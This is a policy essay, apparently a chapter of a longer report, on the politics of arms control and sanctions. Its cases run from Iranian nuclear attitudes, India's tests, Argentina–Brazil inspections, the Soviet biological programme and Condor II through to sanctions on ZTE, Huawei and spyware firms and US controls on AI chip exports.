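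Eight people split between two offers provide very little evidence. Even so, a Newsweek article soon likened the programme to Palestinian claims to Jerusalem, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010).

The same team then ran a much larger study in Farsi, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010). It surveyed 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons. Just over half lived in Iran, and more than four-fifths were men. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the UN. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third included a threat of more UN sanctions if Iran refused.

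Fourteen per cent held nuclear energy as a sacred value, and 13 per cent held nuclear weapons as one. In the energy experiment, adding either the money or the threat made those who held energy sacred predict more anger and approve less of the deal. Neither had this effect in the weapons experiment.

The result for anger is reasonably strong. The evidence for a fall in approval is weaker, because the fall is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a rise. The contrast between energy and weapons is also uncertain. When Dehghani and colleagues tested it directly, the difference fell just short of significance for anger and far short for approval.

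Oddly, the money did not win over the people without a sacred value either. If $40 billion in a questionnaire attracts nobody, respondents may not be treating it as real money, and the experiment is weak evidence of how they would respond to an actual offer.

### What can a survey show about a government's choice?

At best, a survey of citizens can show how much a concession would hurt a leader politically at home, but not how much he cares about that or what he would accept in return. This is a particular problem in Iran, where voters do not choose the supreme leader directly. The small group with sacred values may still matter more than its size suggests, because its members were more religious than the other respondents and closer to the regime.

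Governments also help create such feelings. Iranian officials had compared the nuclear dispute to the country's struggle to nationalise its oil in the 1950s. Leaders who have stirred up pride in a programme may also be able to redirect it, perhaps by calling a compromise a victory. Three years after the second study, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for access to its own frozen money. But it insisted on keeping some enrichment, whereas both experiments had asked about giving up the programme altogether.

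No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments in Iran. Later opinion polls ask related questions, but their results differ widely. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 people taken a few months after the attacks of June 2025. GAMAAN (2025), a Dutch-registered research group, surveyed Iranians about the same war. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports GAMAAN's online poll of more than 31,000 people in June 2026.

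| Poll | Want nuclear weapons | Do not | Ending enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues, Sept–Oct 2025 | 51% | 47% | 75% reject a permanent end in return for sanctions relief |
| GAMAAN, published Nov 2025 | 36% | 49% | 47% would stop to prevent another war, 36% would not |
| Maleki, June 2026 | 27% | 59% | Not reported |

People who answer a stranger's telephone call may hide views that the government dislikes. GAMAAN's 2026 survey reached people through software for evading internet censorship, which probably attracts the government's opponents. Weighting the answers may not fully correct for that. The questions about enrichment also differed in what they offered in return.

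The telephone poll suggests that most people's support for the programme is conditional. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents found limits like those of 2015 at least potentially acceptable if they would expire, but 57 per cent rejected making them permanent. Seventy-two per cent said that any deal must match each Iranian concession with a benefit. Seventy per cent liked the idea of a regional group whose members would renounce nuclear weapons, share enrichment plants and inspect one another. Even among those who wanted Iran to have the bomb, about six in ten were open to a deal like the 2015 one.

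Opinion also changed with events. The share who wanted nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power rose from 36 per cent in 2022 to 51 per cent in 2025, after Israel and Iran began attacking each other. This fits Farago's argument better than the idea that the programme is a fixed national symbol.

### India's tests and the price of recognition

India had long refused to join the NPT, which recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India. In March 1998 a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist BJP took office under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. In May India tested five nuclear devices, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month.

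Vajpayee gave security as a reason in a letter to Bill Clinton, pointing to China and Pakistan, and status as a reason in parliament, where he described nuclear status as India's due and the right of one-sixth of humankind. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* considers the military case weak and argues that both India and Pakistan wanted prestige at home and abroad. Hymans also thinks the change of leader mattered, and says that Jawaharlal Nehru's idea of India had prevailed among its leaders into the 1990s. But earlier governments had already prepared the weapons, so Vajpayee's decision was more about revealing a capability than acquiring one.

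American law required sanctions, so the United States ended most aid, stopped arms sales and credits, and opposed World Bank loans for anything but basic needs. Japan and several other donors suspended aid too. The UN Security Council told India and Pakistan to stop their weapons programmes. India suffered some losses, but its economy kept growing, and a state-owned bank raised about $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad.

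Clinton's officials held long private talks with the Indian government. They wanted India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop producing fissile material for weapons and restrain its missile programme. India kept to a voluntary halt in testing but did not sign the treaty. The US Senate weakened the American case by rejecting the treaty in 1999. Congress had allowed Clinton to waive many of the sanctions within months. George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when he wanted help from India and Pakistan after the attacks on the United States.

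In July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear power. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to IAEA inspectors and continue to refrain from nuclear tests. It eventually put under safeguards 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's first test, exempted India from its ban on sales to countries without full safeguards. The two governments signed their agreement that October.

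Many Indians saw even this deal as submission, though India had obtained foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its arsenal. Singh's opponents could accuse him of surrendering independence to Washington. Left-wing parties withdrew their support from his government over the deal, and he only narrowly survived a confidence vote.

The agreement shows that India would accept inspectors once doing so no longer meant admitting a lower status. It does not show that prestige made the sanctions fail, because India also had two nuclear-armed rivals, and the United States wanted its friendship as a counterweight to China. The agreement also had serious drawbacks. It placed no cap on India's arsenal, and other governments could see that a state which defied the rules had eventually won an exemption.

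### How Argentina and Brazil inspected each other

Argentina and Brazil also refused to join the NPT for many years because they thought it was unfair. Each had an enrichment programme outside international safeguards and suspected that the other might be seeking a bomb. Neither wanted to accept limits dictated by the United States.

Argentina and Brazil built trust by visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, a once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney returned the invitation the following year. In November 1990 their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed to set up a joint system for tracking nuclear material. A treaty in July 1991 banned nuclear explosives and created an inspectorate, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. That December both countries agreed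 to IAEA safeguards.

Argentina and Brazil could each tell their public that their neighbour had accepted the same duties, and both kept their enrichment plants. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after their own arrangement was working. In Hymans's terms, their rivalry looks more sportsmanlike than oppositional, so they could take pride in nuclear technology without feeling that they needed a bomb.

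Democratisation, the usual rival explanation, only partly fits the timing. Civilian presidents replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and they had good reason to bring their armed forces' nuclear projects under control. But the generals had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and Brazil's secret military programme outlasted the return to civilian rule. In 1990, five years into civilian rule, President Collor publicly closed a shaft that the air force had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

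The timing fits an economic explanation better. Argentina and Brazil were both struggling with foreign debt and very high inflation, and exporters were withholding nuclear technology. Menem and Collor wanted foreign investment and better relations with Washington, as Etel Solingen's theory of outward-looking coalitions predicts. Cost and economic policy therefore seem to explain much of the decision to accept binding limits. Mutual inspection better explains why the two governments could accept them without a domestic revolt. Neither country had built a bomb or, as far as outsiders know, firmly decided to, so they gave up less than India would have.

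Some of the pride survived. In 2004 Brazil would not give IAEA inspectors a full view of its centrifuges at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. Brazil and the agency eventually agreed on a compromise that kept parts of the machines hidden.

### Making it easier to yield

These cases suggest some practical rules for negotiators. Private talks let a leader retreat before he has publicly promised not to. Reciprocal terms let him say he made a bargain, which is one reason Rupal Mehta finds that rewards help. Letting the country keep a civilian programme protects whatever pride it takes in its engineers. None of this gives a government a reason to stop if it still thinks it needs the bomb. The 1994 agreement with North Korea collapsed even though it offered reciprocal steps and modern reactors.

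Libya is the harder test, because it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 on very unequal terms. The talks were secret, and Muammar Gaddafi presented the result as his own choice. But Libya kept no enrichment programme, and the United States dismantled nothing in return. American officials flew Libyan centrifuge parts to Tennessee and showed them to reporters. Gaddafi had always boasted of defying the West, yet he accepted this to end his isolation.

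National pride evidently does not always stop a country from accepting unequal terms or giving up its programme. Libya may have found its programme easier to give up because it had bought its centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network and had never got an enrichment plant working. Iran, India, Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, had plants that their own engineers had built and run.

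## Why are programmes with civilian uses harder to limit?

A dual-use programme gives a government a lawful reason to build most of what it needs for a weapon. Iran, Argentina and Brazil, for example, could all defend their enrichment plants as a source of reactor fuel. Other governments can hardly demand a complete halt to such programmes, because the country would also have to give up electricity, medicines or satellites.

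Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet governments have agreed to limit many weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology help explain which agreements are possible: how easily outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use, and how widely people use it.

### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe call the first property distinguishability. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, are developed differently and are kept in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to recognise by its heavy guns and armour, and no shipyard can quickly turn a freighter into one. A vaccine plant is much harder to judge, because the same tanks can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons. Inspectors must look more closely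 when the two versions are harder to tell apart.

Factories that can make many things are especially hard to limit. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to find the machines in German industry that were meant for weapons production. They struggled because many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, according to an appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (2023). One company passed off its artillery production as railway work.

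The second property, integration, is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. It determines how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn about little besides nuclear work, but at a drone factory they might discover commercial secrets, weak points in other military drones, and which buildings to target in a war.

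| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: agreement possible with limited or no inspections | Satellites and anti-satellite weapons since 1970: agreement expected to fail |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". In this cell, governments need close inspections to catch violations but cannot accept what those inspections would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this cell too.

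Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has few other uses. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they mentioned no danger to the rest of their armed forces. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that they were not building a bomb.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a government often refuses to let inspectors check its compliance with weapons limits because they would also learn things that could help an enemy defeat it. They consider fear of cheating an incomplete explanation for why governments don't limit their weapons, since a government can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

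As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Suppose also that the inspecting side will break the deal and exploit what it has learned if that knowledge is worth more than 20 units to it.

| Type of monitoring | Chance of catching a violation | Military value of what inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 20% | 0 |
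| Visits to declared plants | 50% | 10 |
| Visits anywhere at short notice | 80% | 30 |

No deal is possible because only inspectors free to visit any site would catch enough cheating, and their visits would reveal too much information. If the weapon were easier to recognise, satellites alone might catch 60 per cent of cheating. If the technology had fewer other uses, visits to any site might reveal information worth only 10. A change in either of Vaynman and Volpe's two properties would therefore allow a deal.

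In Coe's earlier model, the chance of detection was fixed. In this model, the target can raise that chance by admitting inspectors, but it then expects to do worse in any war that follows.

Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq in the 1990s, arguing that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Pauly puts more weight on Iraq's belief that the sanctions would stay in place whatever it did. Both explanations may be right, but they imply different remedies. A firm promise of sanctions relief could have addressed the second problem, but it would not have made inspections of the palaces any safer for Saddam.

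Between the world wars, France would not trust limits on German arms without inspections, but Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its own military weaknesses. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, however, needed no inspectors, because intelligence services could tell what a shipyard was building.

### Does the theory fit the record?

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes in total. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components and general tools such as semiconductors because governments had little reason to limit these by treaty, so including them would have overstated the support for the theory.

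They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Counting the outcomes by category gives a slightly different result.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | 1 |

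Governments reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where military use was easy to recognise, and in only 4 of the 11 where it was not. Distinguishability therefore seems to matter more than integration, although the numbers are small. The count also groups very different agreements together, including three of the 18 in which the winners of a war imposed the limits on the losers.

The same two researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, so their expectations may have influenced the coding. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, though governments do not seem to have seriously considered limiting them. The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the governments involved stayed the same.

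In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

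Space weapons became harder to limit as civilian spacecraft became more capable. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there, because American officials thought they could recognise an armed satellite. In the 1970s human spaceflight turned to space stations, which required many more manoeuvres and dockings in orbit. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, but the Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian, though they could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites would reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

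The United States and the Soviet Union signed another treaty limiting missiles in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were stalled, so the general state of relations cannot easily explain the difference. Better spy satellites made missiles easier to count, but American intelligence reports from 1971 also described visible differences between Soviet missiles and space rockets.

### The Soviet biological programme

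Biology entered the dead zone in the 1950s, as molecular biology began to spread through medicine, farming and industry. It is the only technology there covered by a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but lets members keep microbes and toxins for peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectorate, so Vaynman and Volpe count it as only moderate support for their theory.

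The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons work. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes it as a secret programme for using dangerous pathogens in war. Some of its institutes also did real medical work, which made the cover story harder to disprove.

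In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied it. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that looked excessive for making vaccines, but their hosts said the work was defensive.

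Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. A new leader can create an opportunity for arms control. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book in which Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, including changes of leadership, can make arms control possible.

That September, Russia, the United States and Britain began what became known as the trilateral process. American and British experts could visit non-military biological sites in Russia, take samples and interview staff. Russian experts would then have the same rights in the United States and Britain. The governments planned to extend the visits to military sites on equal terms.

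The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian experts visited sites that included Pfizer plants, and Russia claimed they had found signs of weapons work. American drug companies worried about their trade secrets. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and Russia kept its three main military laboratories closed. Yeltsin had limited control over his generals, and some veterans of the old programme were still in charge. The American government was also busy securing Russia's nuclear weapons and did not press the matter very hard. By the mid-1990s the process had stalled.

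Vaynman and Volpe's theory fits the companies' objections well. The closed laboratories are weaker evidence, because the Russian army may have been hiding illegal work. A better test came in 2001, when the United States, which had given up its biological weapons decades earlier, rejected a draft inspection system for the whole convention. It argued that the inspections would endanger American business and defence secrets without catching cheats.

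Russia denies having a biological weapons programme, but the suspicion remains. In 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to three Russian defence ministry sites that it linked to such a programme, according to Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. In *The Unravelling* (2026), Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, says Russia does not care about the biological or the chemical weapons treaty. Donald Trump has told the UN General Assembly that his administration will lead an effort to enforce the biological convention, but Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* calls verification one of the hardest problems in arms control.

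Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour when they cannot limit a capability. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Such a ban needs far less inspection because use is easier to observe than research. But other governments can respond only after someone has used the weapon.

### Condor II

Argentina's Condor II missile shows that outside pressure can stop a dual-use programme without solving the inspection problem. The Argentine air force began developing it in the 1980s with help from European companies and backing from Egypt and Iraq. It was meant to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres. Its defenders in Argentina said the technology could launch satellites, which was technically reasonable because a rocket that can carry a warhead that far can also form part of a space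 launcher.

The United States and six other industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missile technology. Its rules treated space launchers like missiles, so an exporter did not have to work out what a buyer intended. The controls made parts harder for the Condor's builders to get, and Egypt withdrew from the project under American pressure.

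President Carlos Menem, who was seeking better relations with Washington, suspended the project in 1990 and cancelled it in 1991, over the air force's objections. The United States wanted more than a promise to use the rocket peacefully, and Argentina sent major parts abroad to be destroyed. Argentina joined the export control group in 1993.

Argentina ended its whole rocket project, so nobody had to judge what each part was for. It could do this because little of its economy depended on the rocket. It kept a civilian space agency, which built satellites with NASA's help and launched them on foreign rockets. A country cannot give up its entire drug industry in the same way.

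The effect of American pressure is still hard to isolate in this case, because the missile was unfinished and expensive, the project's partners were leaving, and Menem also wanted to bring the armed forces under civilian control. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 then made a missile with Iraqi connections much harder to justify. Supplier controls probably helped by making the project less attractive to a government that already had reasons to drop it.

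### How civilian industry can help the coercer

Nuclear power offers a lawful excuse for weapons work, but Miller thinks the monitoring and foreign dependence that come with it cancel out this advantage. In his data for 1954–2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than others, at 0.17 per cent a year against 0.25 per cent. Including reactors under construction makes the rate higher for countries with nuclear energy, but most of that difference disappears once he allows for wealth and industrial capacity.

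He then compared governments that were already seeking a bomb.

| | With nuclear energy | Without nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|
| US assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 15% | 52% |
| US assessments that overestimated it | 48% | 15% |
| Years in which the country faced US nonproliferation sanctions | 29% | 9% |
| Programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

American intelligence was right about equally often in both groups, at 37 and 33 per cent, but nuclear energy mostly replaced underestimates with overestimates. Overestimating helps a coercer notice a programme early but may also lead it to punish a country for more than it has done. The evidence is limited to 60 declassified assessments covering 15 countries.

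A civilian industry can make a country dependent on foreign suppliers, as Sweden's did. In the late 1940s the Swedish government planned to produce electricity and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and diverting them to weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. These produced plutonium less suited to bombs and needed American fuel, which came with inspections. The United States kept the fuel cheap partly to encourage countries to choose such reactors. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but its wish for cheap electricity had given it more to lose by pursuing weapons.

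Taiwan was even more exposed to pressure over nuclear trade. At a 1977 meeting, most officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea also feared losing reactors and fuel, and Canada joined the United States in threatening to withhold them. Taiwan and South Korea also depended on American protection, so nuclear trade was only part of the pressure.

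France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all had nuclear energy programmes and still built bombs. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it put other interests first. South African leaders thought that ending their weapons programme would not end the sanctions against them, because many were also a response to apartheid.

### When does each effect dominate?

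Civilian use should help the coercer when the target's industry needs imports that few countries sell, those imports come with inspections, and the coercer is willing to cut them off. Nuclear power often meets the first two conditions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The light-water reactors promised to North Korea would have created this kind of dependence.

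A programme is harder to limit when the target can make the equipment itself or buy it from many suppliers. Iran built its own enrichment plants, which let it argue that the programme was civilian while leaving it less dependent on foreign fuel. Biotechnology is even harder to limit, because fermenters are ordinary industrial equipment and inspectors could learn trade secrets in any drug factory. Cutting off supplies would also harm patients long before it stopped a small weapons laboratory.

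A coercer can lose leverage as the target's industry matures. Miller cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons; 15 of these countries had nuclear energy programmes. Such facilities make a country less dependent on foreign fuel and bring it closer to being able to build a bomb. The coercer therefore has the most leverage while the target wants a civilian industry but cannot yet supply it alone.

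A supplier country can also lose leverage to rival suppliers. In 2017, American companies had export orders for only 4 of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the leading exporter. The United States could still apply pressure through its banks, aid and alliances, but it increasingly needed Russian or Chinese cooperation to threaten a cutoff of nuclear supplies.

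## Have sanctions stopped companies from developing a capability?

A country that loses one supplier can often find another, but a company that has built its products around one supplier's parts may fail before it can switch. In 2018 the United States brought ZTE, one of China's largest electronics companies, to a standstill within weeks. Sanctions have rarely affected a government so quickly. But ZTE only had to obey American trade law, not give up a product. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the five companies below abandoned a technology because of American pressure, though some lost years of sales.

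| Company | American demand | Main dependence | Relief | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Obey export law and accept monitors | American chips and software | Ban lifted after three months | Paid, replaced its board and resumed business |
| Huawei | No clear terms | Foreign chip factories using American tools | A few licences | Developed home-made chips |
| NSO Group | Show that the abuses have stopped | American technology, investors and customers | None by mid-2026 | Found new owners and kept selling |
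| Intellexa | Show that the abuses have stopped | Banks and business partners | Three executives delisted | Adapted and kept selling |
| Anthropic | Allow every lawful military use | Business with the government and its contractors | Partial, from a court | Refused and sued |

The table leaves out companies that avoided a line of business because they feared sanctions, so it has the same selection effect as a count of sanctioned nuclear programmes.

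### ZTE

ZTE, which makes phones and telecoms networks, broke American sanctions by supplying Iran for years with networks containing American equipment and by shipping equipment to North Korea. It settled the case in March 2017 and paid $892 million in penalties. The Commerce Department also imposed a denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports, but suspended it for seven years on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

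ZTE then told the government that it had disciplined the employees responsible, when it had given them bonuses. On 15 April 2018 the department activated the order (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). ZTE could not make its phones or network equipment without American chips, and in early May it announced that its main operations had ceased. On 13 May Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping were working to get the company "back into business, fast", because China was losing too many jobs. He did this against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the American law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

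Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow at an American bank, and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also had to employ a compliance team for ten years that the Commerce Department selected and oversaw. The department lifted the ban in July, shortly after ZTE deposited the $400 million, but could reactivate it during those ten years if ZTE broke the rules again.

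These terms dealt with both governments' usual worries about a bargain. The monitors could see whether ZTE was cheating, and ZTE would lose its deposit and its suppliers if they caught it. ZTE got its relief almost at once, so it did not have to rely on a distant promise. Even so, Congress nearly overturned the deal. The Senate voted in June to restore the ban, and dropped the measure only when it negotiated the final defence bill with the House of Representatives. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan that year and returned to profit in 2019.

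ZTE is the clearest success among these companies, but its choice was easy because it could save its whole business by following export rules and giving up some customers in Iran and North Korea. If it had been told to stop making telecoms equipment, it would have had little reason to comply, since the company would have been destroyed either way. ZTE also had the backing of China's powerful government, which was negotiating with Trump over trade at the time, and this helped to rescue it.

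### Huawei

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, a much larger Chinese maker of phones and networks, on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to a company on the list, and the department usually refuses to grant one. American prosecutors had already charged Huawei with bank fraud and breaking the sanctions on Iran, and Huawei denied the charges. The US government also feared that the Chinese government could use Huawei's networks to spy on other countries.

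Huawei received no offer like ZTE's. Trump suggested that month that the company might form part of a trade deal, while members of his administration insisted that national security was separate. In September 2021 American prosecutors reached an agreement with Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada had detained almost three years earlier at their request, but the restrictions on the company stayed in force. Pauly's coercive assurance was missing because Huawei could not tell what concession, if any, would bring relief.

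The first restrictions did less damage than many people expected, because Huawei had stockpiled American parts and designed many of its own chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for it. In 2020 the Commerce Department cut off the supply from TSMC by requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. It sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, partly so that Honor could keep buying chips.

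In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. Many American officials had expected export controls to prevent this for longer. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, and it had become the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips. But it still relied partly on foreign factories. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC found that parts it had made for another customer had ended up in one of Huawei's AI processors.

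ZTE got a way out of its US penalty and Huawei did not, but other differences between the companies make it hard to tell how much that mattered. Huawei had far more money and its own chip designers, so it could survive a cutoff that nearly put ZTE out of business. The US government also feared Huawei more, and a fine and a team of monitors would not have removed its worry that the Chinese government could give Huawei orders. Still, a company that sees no way to end a penalty has a strong reason to spend its money on escaping it, as Huawei did.

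### NSO Group and Intellexa

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells governments Pegasus, a program that can secretly take over a phone. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave its reasons in *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), citing evidence that NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments, some of which had used it against officials, journalists and activists.

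The listing is a fairly mild legal penalty. It restricts what Americans can send to NSO, but it does not freeze the company's assets or forbid people to deal with it. SpyLedger's *Mercenary spyware*, an online tracker, found no Treasury sanctions on NSO as of June 2026. The listing still seriously damaged the company's finances, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported, because it deterred people who had no legal duty to stay away. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. A later executive order effectively stopped the US government from buying Pegasus, which closed off a very large customer.

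NSO can apply to be taken off the list by submitting evidence that it has stopped the activities that led to its listing, according to DAWN, a campaign group that opposes its removal. A committee of officials from several departments then reviews the request. NSO has lobbied in Washington to be removed, but in May 2025 American officials said that the Trump administration would not seek the company's removal.

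Proving that the conduct has stopped is difficult because NSO's customers, mostly police forces and intelligence agencies, do not reveal whom they spy on. American investors bought the company in 2025, and it has since published a new transparency report. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* notes that this report, unlike earlier ones, does not detail how many customers NSO rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over human rights abuses. NSO has concentrated on showing that it has new owners and managers, which is easier to demonstrate to a committee than a fall in abuses. The listing has clearly made American approval valuable to the company, but there is much less evidence that it has made Pegasus safer.

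Intellexa, a group of companies founded in 2019 that sells Predator, a rival to Pegasus, was harder to target. In July 2023 the Commerce Department added four of its firms, based in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, to the Entity List (HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* reprints the announcement). The Treasury went further in March and September 2024, when it imposed financial sanctions on companies and seven people connected with the group, including its founder, Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence official.

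On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three of the seven from its sanctions list, but Dilian remained on it. The Treasury's notice gave no explanation, though an unnamed American official said each of the three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa, according to iTnews' *Three spyware-linked executives removed from US sanctions list*. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* quotes researchers who wanted to know when the three had left and what they were doing now.

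Lifting sanctions on individuals who leave a company is sensible in principle, because it gives skilled people a reason to quit. But the company can stay in business even if every sanctioned individual leaves. A few weeks before the Treasury removed the names, Google's security researchers reported that Intellexa had got around the restrictions and was still selling. The Greek site Dnews, relaying a Bloomberg story, says that Senate committee staff asked on 10 December for a briefing about this evasion. They had not received one when the Treasury removed the names, and five Democratic senators later wrote to ask why.

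ZTE had to let American monitors watch it for ten years. The public has seen no evidence of how the three executives proved their separation, however, so the people still on the list cannot tell how much they would have to give up to get off it.

### Controls on AI chips

The American controls on AI chips apply to a whole country. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It has changed the rules several times since, both tightening and loosening them.

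| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most powerful AI chips and for chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had slowed down to comply with the first rules |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| August 2025 | H20 sales resume in principle, with 15 per cent of the revenue going to the US government |
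| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200, with a 25 per cent share for the government |
| November 2026 | New licence rules for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The United States attached no demand to these controls, so neither the Chinese government nor a Chinese AI developer could end them by pausing a project, admitting inspectors or accepting a limit on its models. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said shortly before the first rules that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Keeping such a lead requires the other country to stay behind, whatever it promises. In the terms used earlier for UN sanctions, the controls constrain their targets but do not try to coerce them. No Chinese company has stopped building AI, but a fairer test of the controls is how many chips Chinese developers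 have had to do without.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Chinese developers have been short of chips, but far from cut off. Many legally bought Nvidia's slowed-down chips before the US tightened its rules in October 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that surprised American competitors in January 2025, said it had trained its main model on 2,048 of these chips. Because chips last for several years, export controls take time to have an effect.

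Other companies got chips illegally. Little is known about the scale of the smuggling. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Enforcement can also be slow. In 2024, American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, because they suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list a month later, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, ten days after the Treasury secretary publicly complained about the delay.

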